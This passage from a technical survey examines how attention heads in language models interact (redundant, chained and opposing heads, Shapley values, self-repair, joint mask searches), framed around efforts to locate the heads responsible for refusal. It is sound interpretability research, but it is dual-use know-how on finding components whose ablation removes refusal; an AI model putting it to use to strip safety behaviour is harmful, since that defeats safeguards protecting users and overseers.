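Das and Kempe later extended the guarantee to functions that are only partly submodular. They measure how far a function departs from diminishing returns with the submodularity ratio, which compares what the heads in a set $S$ add separately to an existing set $L$ with what they add together:

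$$\gamma = \min_{L,S} \frac{\sum_{h \in S} \left[v(L \cup \{h\}) - v(L)\right]}{v(L \cup S) - v(L)}$$

*Scalable Greedy Feature Selection via Weak Submodularity* (2017) notes that a monotone function is submodular exactly when this fraction never falls below 1. Greedy search reaches at least $1 - e^{-\gamma}$ of the optimum, where $\gamma$ is the smallest value of the fraction. For A and B the fraction is 0/0.85, so the guarantee is zero.

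If A and B each had an individual effect of 0.12, the ratio would be 0.24/0.85, or 0.28, and the guarantee would be about 25%. *Guarantees for Greedy Maximization of Non-submodular Functions with Applications* (2017) proves a slightly better bound of $\gamma$ for functions with increasing returns, or 28% here. Greedy selection finds the best group in that case, as shown above. These bounds describe the worst case and may not be very informative about a particular model.

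Chained heads satisfy the diminishing-returns condition, since Q adds 0.6 alone and nothing once P is in the set. The guarantee can therefore hold for a group that omits half of a chain. Opposing heads violate monotonicity, because adding T to a set lowers the effect. Harmful compliance also violated monotonicity in Zhou and colleagues' measurements, falling when they ablated a fourth and fifth head. Even if Sahara's own score satisfied both conditions, the guarantee would apply only to changes in the activations, which did not always correspond to a loss of refusal.

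### Shapley values

Another approach is to average a head's effect over many different states of the model. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, was designed to divide a joint payoff fairly among players. Applied to heads, it requires ablating them one after another in every possible order and averaging how much each one adds when its turn comes. For $n$ heads forming the set $N$, the value of head $i$ is

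$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right]$$

The four heads in the example can be ablated in 24 orders. Ablating A adds 0.85 to the effect if B has already been ablated, and nothing otherwise. B comes before A in half of the orders, so A has a Shapley value of 0.425, and so does B. C always adds 0.10 and D always adds 0.05. The four values sum to 1.00, the effect of ablating all four heads. A, B and C have the three highest values, and they are also the group of three whose ablation has the largest effect.

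The values show that A and B matter, but not how they work together. Two redundant heads with a joint effect of 0.6 would each get 0.3, as would the chained heads P and Q, or two independent heads that each lower refusal by 0.3 when ablated. Distinguishing these cases also requires the interactions. Choosing the heads with the highest values can also fail if too few are chosen. Three redundant heads, any one of which is enough to maintain refusal, might have a joint effect of 0.9 and so a value of 0.3 each. A researcher who can ablate only two heads would choose two of these, and refusal would not change.

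Exact Shapley values can't practically be computed for a real model, because the sum covers every possible set of heads. *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (2024) approximates them to study how heads contribute to grammatical judgements. A head that works against the right answer gets a negative value. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) uses a pairwise approximation for the 704 heads of the small model TinyLlama on 500 mathematics problems, and finds the most influential heads in the middle layers.

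A simple pairwise formula takes the effect of removing a head alone and adds half of the head's interaction with each of the others. For A this gives 0 + 0.85/2 = 0.425, which is exact. For three redundant heads it gives zero, because the effect appears only when all three are gone. Removing heads in randomly sampled orders avoids this error, but in a model with 1,024 heads, about half of the others are already gone, on average, when a given head is removed. The model may be incoherent by then, with no refusal left to measure.

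### Restoring heads instead of removing them

Redundant heads become easy to find if the experiment runs in reverse. Suppose a researcher ablates all the relevant heads and then restores some of them. Restoring either A or B alone recovers 0.85 of refusal, because each can produce refusal without the other. With chained heads, restoring P alone recovers no refusal while Q is still ablated.

| Pair | Drop after removing one | Drop after removing both | Gain from restoring one | Gain from restoring both |
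|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (redundant) | 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| P and Q (chained) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C and D (independent) | 0.10 or 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 or 0.05 | 0.15 |

For each pair of heads, the interaction under restoration is the negative of the interaction under removal. Restoring A while B stays ablated gains $v(AB) - v(B)$, and restoring B while A stays ablated gains $v(AB) - v(A)$. Subtracting both from the joint gain $v(AB)$ leaves $v(A) + v(B) - v(AB)$, which is $-I(A,B)$. Removing heads one at a time therefore misses redundant heads, and restoring them one at a time misses chained heads, while both tests detect independent heads.

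The one exception is when Q reads the output of P, as the neuron does in the "Nobel Peace" example. Restoring Q's saved output alone then recovers the refusal, and restoration hides only P's contribution.

Mueller recommends using both directions and counting a component as a cause if removing it weakens the behaviour or inserting it produces the behaviour.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, turned this contrast into a method for finding circuits. They classify edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another, by how they combine at a shared receiver. In an AND gate, the receiver needs all of its inputs, as with chained heads. In an OR gate, any one input is enough, as with redundant heads. In an ADDER gate, each input contributes its own amount.

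They built the three gates in a toy transformer with one layer and two heads. Each head outputs 1, except in the ADDER gate, where the second head outputs 1.5. The receiver applies a simple function to the sum $x$ of the two outputs. In the functions below, ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero.

| Gate | Receiver's function | Both heads work | Only the first works | Only the second works | Neither works |
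|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ReLU(x − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | ReLU(x) | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

Chen and colleagues tested three existing search methods on this model. The greedy one, ACDC, works in the opposite direction from Sahara, starting with the full model and permanently removing each edge that can be cut with little effect. In the OR gate, it removes one edge without any effect and then has to keep the other because the output now depends on it. EdgePruning, which learns a mask over all edges at once, also kept only one of the two. Which edge was kept depended on the search order in ACDC and on the mask's starting values in EdgePruning. EAP, which estimates each edge's effect from gradients while all other edges are intact, found neither edge.

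EdgePruning's result shows that a joint search can also miss a redundant component. EdgePruning looks for the smallest set of edges that preserves the behaviour, so it needs only one of two redundant edges. A search for the smallest set whose removal destroys the behaviour would need both redundant edges, but only one edge of each AND gate. The results of a joint search therefore depend on its objective as well as on considering all components together.

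To find complete gates, Chen and colleagues run each search twice, once by removal and once by restoration. They assign edges found only by removal to AND gates, edges found only by restoration to OR gates, and edges found by both to ADDER gates. This works only if the two searches return about the same number of edges. If the removal search returns many more, for example, it finds some ADDER edges that the restoration search misses, and these are mistaken for AND edges.

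They applied the method to GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John and on two others, one about comparing years and one about grammatical agreement. As a check, they removed one or two edges leading to the same receiver. For AND edges, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. Removing a single OR edge did little, and removing two ADDER edges did much more damage than removing one. These results fit the definitions, but the classification already relies on the effects of single removals, so only the two-edge results are a new test.

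Removing the combined circuits from the model hurt performance more than removing circuits of the same size found by removal alone, as one would expect if the removal-only circuits had left out redundant edges. The combined circuits also varied less between runs. The researchers extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges that differed between each pair. For 1,000-edge circuits on the Mary and John task, adding the restoration search reduced the average difference by about 22 edges for ACDC, 5 for EAP and 90 for EdgePruning.

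When the circuits had to perform the task alone, the combined ones did about as well as those found by removal. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes a practical advantage hard to demonstrate. In GPT-2 small, ADDER gates also contributed much more to the output than AND or OR gates did. The three categories are idealised, because two heads can be partly redundant.

The gates corresponded to known functions on the Mary and John task. OR gates almost always received edges from components with the same function, which suggests the components were interchangeable. AND gates usually combined components with different functions.

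### Interactions created by the measure

Counting refusals can make heads appear to interact even when their contributions just add up, as in the earlier example of a refusal margin. The same happens if five heads each add 1 to a refusal score and the model refuses whenever the score is above 2.5. The last column below shows the probability of refusal if a logistic function centred on 2.5 replaces that threshold.

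| Heads ablated | Score | Does the model refuse? | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | Yes | 0.92 |
| 1 | 4 | Yes | 0.82 |
| 2 | 3 | Yes | 0.62 |
| 3 | 2 | No | 0.38 |
| 4 | 1 | No | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0 | No | 0.08 |

The heads look redundant if we measure only whether the model refuses, and greedy selection then has no basis for its first two choices. Measuring the probability of refusal reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Ablating one head lowers the probability by 0.11 and ablating two lowers it by 0.30, an apparent interaction of about 0.09. Only the score, which here equals the log-odds of refusal plus a constant, falls by the same amount with each head ablated.

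Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend continuous measures that are roughly linear in the logits, the scores a model gives each possible next token before converting them to probabilities. In their experience, most effects of replacing activations add up on that scale. An increase of 2 in a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. They also warn that a yes-or-no measure can make one of many contributors look decisive because that contributor happens to push the model over the threshold.

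The threshold is still a real property of the model's behaviour. Counting refusals shows how many ablations refusal can withstand, which is two in this example. A threshold can also hide a real interaction. If two redundant heads together contributed 2 to a score of 5, ablating both would leave 3, and the model would still refuse.

### What a group of heads must satisfy

A claim that a group of heads is responsible for refusal can mean several things, which four criteria separate.

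- Necessity requires that ablating the group removes refusal.
- Sufficiency requires that refusal survives when only the group is working.
- Completeness requires that the group leaves out nothing that contributes, including redundant heads.
- Minimality requires that every head in the group makes a difference in at least some circumstances.

Wang and colleagues give a precise test for completeness. Let $F(C)$ be the performance of circuit $C$ with everything outside it ablated, and let $M$ be the full model. The circuit is complete if

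$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

is small for every subset $K$ of the circuit. In other words, the circuit and the model should respond similarly to the same ablations. For minimality, they require that each component $h$ has some set $K$ of other components whose ablation makes $h$ matter, so that $F(C \setminus K)$ and $F(C \setminus (K \cup \{h\}))$ differ clearly. Head B passes this test because it matters once A is gone. A test that ablated only B would wrongly exclude it.

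The table applies the criteria to the four-head example, with an irrelevant head E added. The incompleteness column gives the largest difference over all $K$, so lower is better.

| Group | Refusal lost without the group | Refusal left with only the group | Incompleteness | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.85 | 1.00 | Yes |
| A, C, D | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.85 | Yes |
| A, B | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Yes |
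| A, B, C, D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | Yes |
| A, B, C, D, E | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | No |

The group of A, C and D reproduces all of the model's refusals, but ablating it removes only 15% of them because B takes over. A test of sufficiency alone would not reveal B's role. Sufficiency is also hard to test for refusal, because ablating every head outside a small group would probably leave a chat model unable to write. It is more practical to insert the group's outputs into a run on a harmless request.

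It is hard to show that a circuit is complete, even in a small model. The circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed for GPT-2 small achieved 87% of the model's performance, and it seemed complete when they ablated random subsets or whole classes of heads. But a greedy search for the worst subset found differences between the circuit and the model as large as 87% of the model's original performance. A group of refusal heads that passes a few ablation tests could be similarly incomplete.

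*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) defines several strengths of minimality for circuits that have to reproduce a model's behaviour. A circuit is locally minimal if removing any single component breaks it, subset-minimal if removing any combination of components breaks it, and cardinally minimal if no working circuit has fewer components. In one of the paper's examples, two opposing components cancel each other exactly, so removing either one breaks the circuit but removing both does not. A greedy search that removes one component at a time can therefore stop with both unnecessary components still in the circuit. This problem does not arise if adding components to a working circuit never breaks it.

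Hadad and colleagues also study blocking sets, which are sets of components whose removal prevents a behaviour. Under the same condition, they prove that a smallest blocking set is a smallest set that shares at least one component with every circuit sufficient for the behaviour, and that the same holds with circuits and blocking sets swapped. In the four-head example, if preserving 80% of refusal counts as success, A and B are each a working circuit alone, so the smallest blocking set contains both. When two heads are chained, the circuit needs both, and either one alone is a blocking set. Studies that search for heads whose ablation ends refusal are looking for a blocking set, and we cannot infer from the size of that set how many heads the model needs in order to refuse. Hadad and colleagues ran their experiments on image-recognition networks because current verification methods do not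 scale to state-of-the-art models.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six published circuits against strict versions of similar criteria: whether each circuit performed as well as the full model, whether removing it eliminated all information relevant to the task, and whether it had no unnecessary edges (minimality). The two circuits that researchers had built into models by hand passed every test. Of the four discovered in trained models, one passed the removal and minimality tests, another passed only minimality, and two, including the circuit of Wang and colleagues, passed none. The discovered circuits still differed greatly from random subnetworks, but Shi and colleagues could remove 20% of the edges from two of them with little effect.

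## How strongly heads interact in trained models

Chu and colleagues' second premise is that heads interact. The clearest evidence comes from tasks such as completing a sentence with a name or a fact. The right answer in these tasks is a single token, so researchers can measure how an ablation changes that token's logit. This avoids most of the false interactions that a refusal threshold creates.

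### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* describes a circuit for the Mary and John task with 26 heads in seven classes. Three are the main name movers, which write the correct name to the output. Eight are backup name movers, which contribute little in the intact model but take over when the main ones are removed.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well the backups compensate. In the intact model, the logit of the right name exceeds that of the other name by 2.57. Ablating all three name movers changes this margin by only 0.28, or 11%. Ablating them together with the eight backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the 11 heads' separate effects. The interaction is therefore positive, as expected of redundant heads, and makes up nearly half of the joint effect.

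Single-head scores mostly fail to identify the backup heads. Gong and colleagues ranked the other 141 heads of the model in several ways and computed how often each ranking placed a backup head above a non-backup head. A random ranking would score 0.5 on average.

| Ranking | Backup ranks higher |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head in the intact model | 0.60 |
| Effect of ablating it after the name movers | 0.76 |
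| Growth from the first effect to the second | 0.94 |

The second ranking resembles what greedy selection does once it has chosen the three name movers. It does worse than the third because it also gives high scores to heads that mattered all along. Those heads belong in a set chosen for the largest joint effect, so the 0.76 is not a serious fault in greedy selection. The bigger problem is that greedy selection has to choose the name movers first, and with a combined effect of 0.28 they may not stand out. The growth method avoids this problem only because the researcher supplies the name movers at the start.

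The backups respond to the loss of particular heads rather than to any disturbance. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change to the output. With these sets in place of the name movers, the growth ranking recovered the backups at only 0.40, no better than chance. They also ablated the name movers while holding the heads with the highest growth scores at their normal outputs. The margin then fell sharply, so the repair does depend on changes in those heads.

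In eight other models from six architecture families, adding heads with high growth scores to a circuit completed it better than adding the same number of random heads. This extends the finding beyond GPT-2, though random selection is a weak baseline.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport a named athlete plays. They ablated whole attention layers instead of single heads, replacing each layer's output with outputs from other prompts in the set.

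They compared each layer's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the logit of the predicted token when everything else stays fixed. The total effect is how much that logit changes after the ablation, once later layers have responded. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one might expect it to be larger because later layers use the ablated layer's output.

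McGrath and colleagues traced the difference to two responses. A later attention layer increased its contribution, which they named the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the predicted token, also lowered it less. At middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Ablating a layer that directly adds 1.0 to the logit would then reduce the logit by only about 0.3. The MLPs' share of the compensation grew with depth, reaching almost all of it by layer 23 of 32.

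Backup heads and suppressor heads affect local attribution differently. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that head N adds 1.0 to the margin of the right answer. In one model, its partner is a backup head that adds nothing while N is active and 0.7 when N is removed. In another, its partner is a suppressor head that cancels 70% of whatever N adds.

| | Backup | Suppressor |
|---|---|---|
| Margin in the intact model | 1.0 | 0.3 |
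| Loss from ablating N | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Loss from ablating the partner | 0 | −0.7 |
| Loss from ablating both | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Interaction | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Ablating N has the same effect in both models, and the interactions are equal. But ablating the pair does more damage than ablating N alone only in the model with the backup; in the model with the suppressor, the damage is the same. Evidence of compensation, or even of a positive interaction, therefore does not establish that single ablations have missed a group of cooperating heads. Where the compensation comes from MLPs, a search over heads cannot find the compensating component.

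*Interpretability in the Wild* suggested that backups might result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. DeepMind trained the Chinchilla model without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Ablating a whole layer is a large disturbance, and both of these studies used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore ablated single heads on ordinary training text, including a million tokens for the model Pythia-1B. They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text and defined self-repair as

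$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the logit of the correct next token and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

In models of several families and sizes, many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. But the amount varied widely from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes later components did not compensate for the head's removal at all, and sometimes they overcompensated, so the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that no single mechanism was likely to explain all of the self-repair.

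One mechanism they identified is layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ proportional to its length. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, so the factor falls to $S'$ and everything that remains is scaled up. If nothing else responds, the change in the logit is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

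Suppose the original logit is 12, the head directly adds 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.24 − 0.51 = −0.27 instead of −0.5, so a 2% change in scale offsets almost half of the head's contribution. Normalisation restored around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough indication.

The strength of the rescaling depends on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, the ratio exceeded 1 on 91% of the tokens examined when the head's output was replaced with its output on other text, 99% when it was replaced with a mean, and 100% when it was replaced with zero. Some apparent self-repair therefore comes from the intervention itself. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation factor fixed.

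In the second mechanism, MLP neurons cancel part of what an earlier head writes, as the suppressor in the table does. A few neurons often did much of the repair. In Llama-7B, the most active of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. These neurons differed between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that contributed most to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens.

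Heads can also suppress predictions. Rushing and Nanda cite work by McDougall and colleagues on a head in GPT-2 small that lowers the logit of a token the model is already about to predict. When an earlier head that promotes the token is removed, the suppressing head has less to act on and lowers the logit by less.

Rushing and Nanda also questioned whether backups are a distinct kind of head. The backup name movers of GPT-2 small sometimes move names on more general text, even when nothing has been ablated. Perhaps an early part of the model signals that a name is needed, and the first capable head supplies it and cancels the signal. If that head is missing, the signal persists and a later head responds to it. However, some basic types of head do not seem to have backups, which is evidence against this explanation.

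Single ablations can still identify important heads despite self-repair, because repair was incomplete on average and a few components matter far more than the rest. Even when an ablation underestimates an important head's effect by a large proportion, the head often stays near the top of the ranking. Rushing and Nanda expect errors mainly in borderline cases and on narrow sets of prompts where repair is nearly complete.

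### Compensation already present in the intact model

More recently, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) question in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* whether self-repair is a reaction to ablation at all. They studied four instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, judging whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. They gradually changed the signal in these neurons and measured how the contributions of later components responded.

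They put the signal on a scale $\lambda$, where 1 is its normal value, −1 is its value on a matching statement of the opposite kind, and 0 is halfway between. If a component is a dormant backup that switches on when the core fails, its contribution should stay flat and then rise beyond some point. Instead the contributions followed roughly straight lines:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

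Of the 81 later neurons and other directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope $\gamma$ reliably different from zero. Fifty-two of those slopes were negative, so the component's contribution to the verdict rose as the core's signal weakened. Many of these components worked against the verdict in the intact model, and removing the core's signal reduced that effect. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ predicted the contributions at two intermediate values fairly well, with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model.

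A nonzero slope is an interaction even if the line is straight, because the later component's contribution would be the same at every $\lambda$ if it did not depend on the core. A straight line does rule out a sudden switch, at least in the range tested.

Ahmad and colleagues applied the same test to GPT-2 small and found that seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, all with negative slopes. They conclude that the backup behaviour there also comes from releasing a coupling already active in the intact model. Gong and colleagues describe backups as dormant, but the two accounts are closer than that suggests. A single-head score of 0.60 is slightly better than chance, so the documented backups are not perfectly hidden in the intact model, and in both accounts the size of a backup's contribution depends on whether the main heads are working.

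In Ahmad and colleagues' study of true and false statements, normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation, much less than the 30% Rushing and Nanda reported. This may be because Ahmad and colleagues replaced the core's signal with one from a matching statement, which does not necessarily shorten the residual stream. Their evidence from the larger models covers one task and mostly individual neurons, so it does not establish how often whole heads compensate for each other.

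Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found opposition between layers without ablating anything. They compared the vectors that each pair of layers adds to the residual stream across about 100,000 tokens. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, neighbouring layers tended to add partly opposite vectors, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 and values as low as −0.4 (−1 means exactly opposite). Layers further apart did not show this pattern. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion.

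The pattern was missing from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models. GPT-2 small, the source of the most detailed evidence on backup heads, may therefore not be typical of newer models. The study did not include Llama 2, the model family used for most of the refusal results reported so far. In the OLMo models, the opposition appeared gradually during pretraining, before any training to refuse.

How particular heads interact can also change during training. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) describes two heads in the same layer of Pythia-14M that attend to words that clarify an ambiguous word's meaning. Early in training, ablating both heads disrupted the layer's representations much more than ablating either alone. By the end, ablating one of them was nearly as disruptive as ablating both. The other head may have become part of a chain or stopped contributing, but the comparison does not show which.

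### Coalitions of heads

The studies of self-repair start with a component known to matter and look for others that respond. Qu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative or Competitive?*, a study presented at ACL, a conference on computational linguistics, instead measured interactions among all combinations within a layer. They used the Harsanyi dividend from game theory, which isolates what a group adds beyond the contributions of its smaller subgroups:

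$$w(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T)$$

Here $v(T)$ is the model's performance when the heads in $T$ are active and the other heads under study are ablated. If performance with neither head active counts as zero, the dividend for two heads is the value with both active minus the sum of the values with each active alone. Qu and colleagues call a positive dividend cooperative and a negative one competitive.

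The terms "cooperative" and "competitive" can mislead readers who compare these results with ablation studies. The redundant heads A and B from the four-head example preserve 0.85 of refusal either alone or together, so they count as competitive, with a dividend of 0.85 − 0.85 − 0.85 = −0.85. The chained heads P and Q preserve nothing alone and 0.6 together, so they count as cooperative, with a dividend of 0.6. Redundant heads, which single ablations miss, would therefore appear among the competitive combinations.

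Qu and colleagues computed the dividends for models in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, measuring performance as the log-odds of the right answer. Most combinations of heads within a layer had dividends close to zero, which means they interacted little. Only a few had clearly positive dividends, and some had negative ones.

The search covered only some of the possible interactions. A layer with 32 heads has more than four billion subsets, so the researchers treated heads that share the same keys and values as one unit, which gave eight units and 256 subsets per layer. The search could not detect interactions inside a unit or between layers, such as those between the main name movers in GPT-2 small and their backups in later layers. The researchers also ablated heads by flattening their attention, which can itself introduce misleading signals.

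They then used the dividends to improve the models. In each layer, they left the group of heads with the largest dividend unchanged and reduced unusually strong attention weights in the other heads. This usually raised performance across 17 benchmarks. On eight text-classification datasets, the average accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 66.5% to 77.0%, compared with 68.2% for an adapted version of Sahara. On six multiple-choice datasets, it rose from 81.8% to 83.5%.

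Leaving the group alone mattered, because adjusting every head made the model worse than the original. But the benchmarks mainly test the effect of adjusting attention, and none of the comparisons applies the same adjustment while leaving alone a group chosen by single-head scores. Qu and colleagues also report that the total of all dividends in each layer rose sharply, which they interpret as more cooperation. However, the dividends of all groups add up to the model's score with every head active, a property they list themselves. A higher total may therefore only mean that the model gave the right answer with more confidence.

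### Finding a few interactions among many

If most interactions are close to zero, it may not be necessary to test every subset of components. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) relies on this sparsity to find interactions among parts of a model's input, such as the words of a long text. It expresses the model's output as a sum of terms, one for each subset of words, using a Fourier transform adapted to words that are either present or masked. A decoding algorithm then finds the few large terms from a limited number of masked inputs.

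Earlier methods for measuring interactions could handle about 20 input features, while SPEX handles about 1,000. On long inputs, it reproduced the model's outputs up to 20% more faithfully than methods that score each feature separately. The SPEX experiments concern inputs, but Llama-2-7b-chat has about 1,000 heads, so a similar search over heads is at least conceivable.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler et al., 2025) studies attention heads with a variant of SPEX that needs about a tenth as many runs. It also exploits the fact that large interactions among several features usually come with interactions among smaller groups of those features. The method fits decision trees to the outputs of masked runs and extracts the important interactions from the trees. On a question-answering task, it found interactions between heads both within and across layers. The researchers used these interactions to prune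 more heads than single-head scores allowed.

This is direct evidence that interactions between heads can matter in practice, but it comes from pruning, where the goal is to find heads that can be removed without losing an ability. In a search for refusal heads, the goal is to find heads whose removal eliminates a behaviour. Redundant heads can cause errors in both tasks, because they would look safe to prune if heads were ranked individually.

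Interacting heads may show no effect when ablated one at a time, even when the regularity that ProxySPEX relies on holds. In the Fourier representation used by SPEX, a head's own term averages its effect over all possible masks, so heads A and B each have a sizeable term even though ablating either one from the intact model changes nothing.

### When effects nearly add up

In some settings, interactions make little difference to the ranking of heads. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of prompts to measure each head's effect in two ways, by removing the head and by restoring it. The difference between the two effects is the head's interaction with the rest of the model. If this difference is zero for every head, both tests rank the heads identically.

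| Task | Model | Second prompt | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | GPT-2 small | One word changed | 0.996 |
| Mary and John | GPT-2 small | The two names swapped | 0.919 |
| Mary and John | GPT-2 small | Less similar | 0.509 |
| Mary and John | GPT-2 medium | Less similar | 0.15 |
| Comparing years | GPT-2 XL | Less similar | 0.10 |

The same model on the same task can thus seem nearly additive or strongly interactive, depending on the second prompt. Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain this with an upper bound on the interaction:

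$$|\text{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\| \, \|\delta_B\| \, \max \|\nabla^2 \Psi\|$$

The first factor is how much the head's output changes between the two prompts, and the second is how much everything that bypasses the head changes. The third is the greatest curvature of the later computation $\Psi$, which is zero if that computation is linear. The first two factors are small when the prompts are similar. Harmful and harmless requests often differ in many words, so they should produce larger interactions unless a researcher matches them closely.

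The study also confirms, in a trained model, that removal and restoration miss different heads. Backup name movers scored low under removal. Heads that detect repeated names or attend to the previous token scored near zero under restoration, because they matter only when other heads are also active.

A more direct test of additivity is to ablate many random subsets of components and see how well the sum of individual scores predicts the results. COAR, a component-attribution method developed by Shah, Ilyas and Madry (2024), gets its scores by fitting a linear model to such data. If the linear model is accurate, effects add up well over typical subsets, but a few strong interactions could still exist.

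Suppose 100 independent heads each lower a refusal score by 0.10 when ablated. Two other heads, A and B, are redundant, so ablating both lowers the score by 0.85 but ablating only one has no effect. If every head has a 10% chance of being ablated, A and B are both ablated in only 1% of the subsets. The best linear model then assigns 0.10 to each independent head and 0.085 each to A and B. Its predictions correlate with the true effects at 0.97, but it ranks A and B below all the other heads and predicts that ablating both will lower the score by 0.17, a fifth of the true effect.

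The scores also depend on how many heads each subset ablates. If every head had a 50% chance of being ablated, A and B would each score 0.425, the same as their Shapley values in the four-head example, and would rank first. Ablating either one alone in the intact model gives it a score of zero. The two kinds of score can differ greatly even if both are correct, because a score from random subsets averages a head's effect over many versions of the model with other heads ablated, while a single-head score measures it only in the intact model.

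A head can also get a misleadingly low score when it has opposite effects along different paths. This is a particular problem for attribution patching, a fast method that estimates the effects of all heads from gradients instead of ablating each one. Kramár and colleagues (2024) developed AtP*, a version that blocks some of the gradient's paths so that opposite effects are less likely to cancel. They also proposed ablating random subsets of low-scoring components to check whether the method missed anything important.

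Preventing cancellation within a head does not reveal a backup for another head. In Gong and colleagues' comparison, the gradient correction from AtP* scored 0.67 at finding backup name movers in the intact model. The score rose to 0.94 when they applied the correction before and after ablating the main name movers and ranked heads by the change. The check with random subsets can detect redundancy, since a random subset of half the heads includes both members of a redundant pair about a quarter of the time. However, only about one in 2,000 such subsets would include all 11 name movers and backups.

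## Optimising over all heads at once

In a joint search, researchers run the model with a mask over all its heads, measure the result, and adjust the whole mask to improve that result. They first developed these searches on harmless tasks such as translation and image editing, and later applied them to refusal in methods such as GOSV and SafeSeek.

### The objective

Let $m_h$ be 1 if a mask ablates head $h$ and 0 if it leaves the head intact. Gradient descent can't adjust these values directly because nothing lies between 0 and 1. The usual solution is to adjust probabilities instead. Each head gets a number $\theta_h$, and the sigmoid function turns it into an ablation probability $p_h = \sigma(\theta_h) = 1/(1+e^{-\theta_h})$. The search then draws masks at random, independently for each head, and minimises

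$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{m \sim p_\theta}\left[L(m)\right] + \lambda \sum_h p_h$$

The first term is the expected task loss, where $L(m)$ is the model's loss under mask $m$. The second is a sparsity penalty, equal to $\lambda$ times the expected number of ablated heads. With $\lambda = 0.05$, ablating another head lowers the objective only if it reduces the task loss by more than 0.05.

The loss depends on the purpose of the search. To find heads that a behaviour depends on, researchers choose a loss that is low when the behaviour disappears. To find a small set of heads that can perform a task, they use the ordinary error on that task and penalise the number of heads left working, so the penalty becomes $\lambda \sum_h (1 - p_h)$.

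### Three ways to train a mask

One way is to sample masks and use only the loss of each run. The score-function estimator, better known as REINFORCE, relies on the identity

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[L(m)] = \mathbb{E}\left[L(m)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(m)\right]$$

The log-probability of a head's setting is $\log p_h$ if the mask ablates it and $\log(1-p_h)$ if not. The derivatives with respect to $\theta_h$ are $1 - p_h$ and $-p_h$, so a single expression covers both cases:

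$$\text{gradient estimate for head } h = \left(m_h - \sigma(\theta_h)\right) L(m)$$

Suppose a head has an ablation probability of 0.5, and the loss is 2 with the head ablated and 1 with it intact. A run without the head gives a gradient estimate of 0.5 × 2 = 1, a run with it gives −0.5 × 1 = −0.5, and the average is 0.25. Because this is positive, gradient descent lowers $\theta_h$, and later masks ablate the head less often. This method has the advantage that every sampled mask is a real on-or-off ablation, but its gradient estimates are noisy. The same loss enters the estimate for every head, so even heads with no effect get random updates, which cancel out only over many samples.

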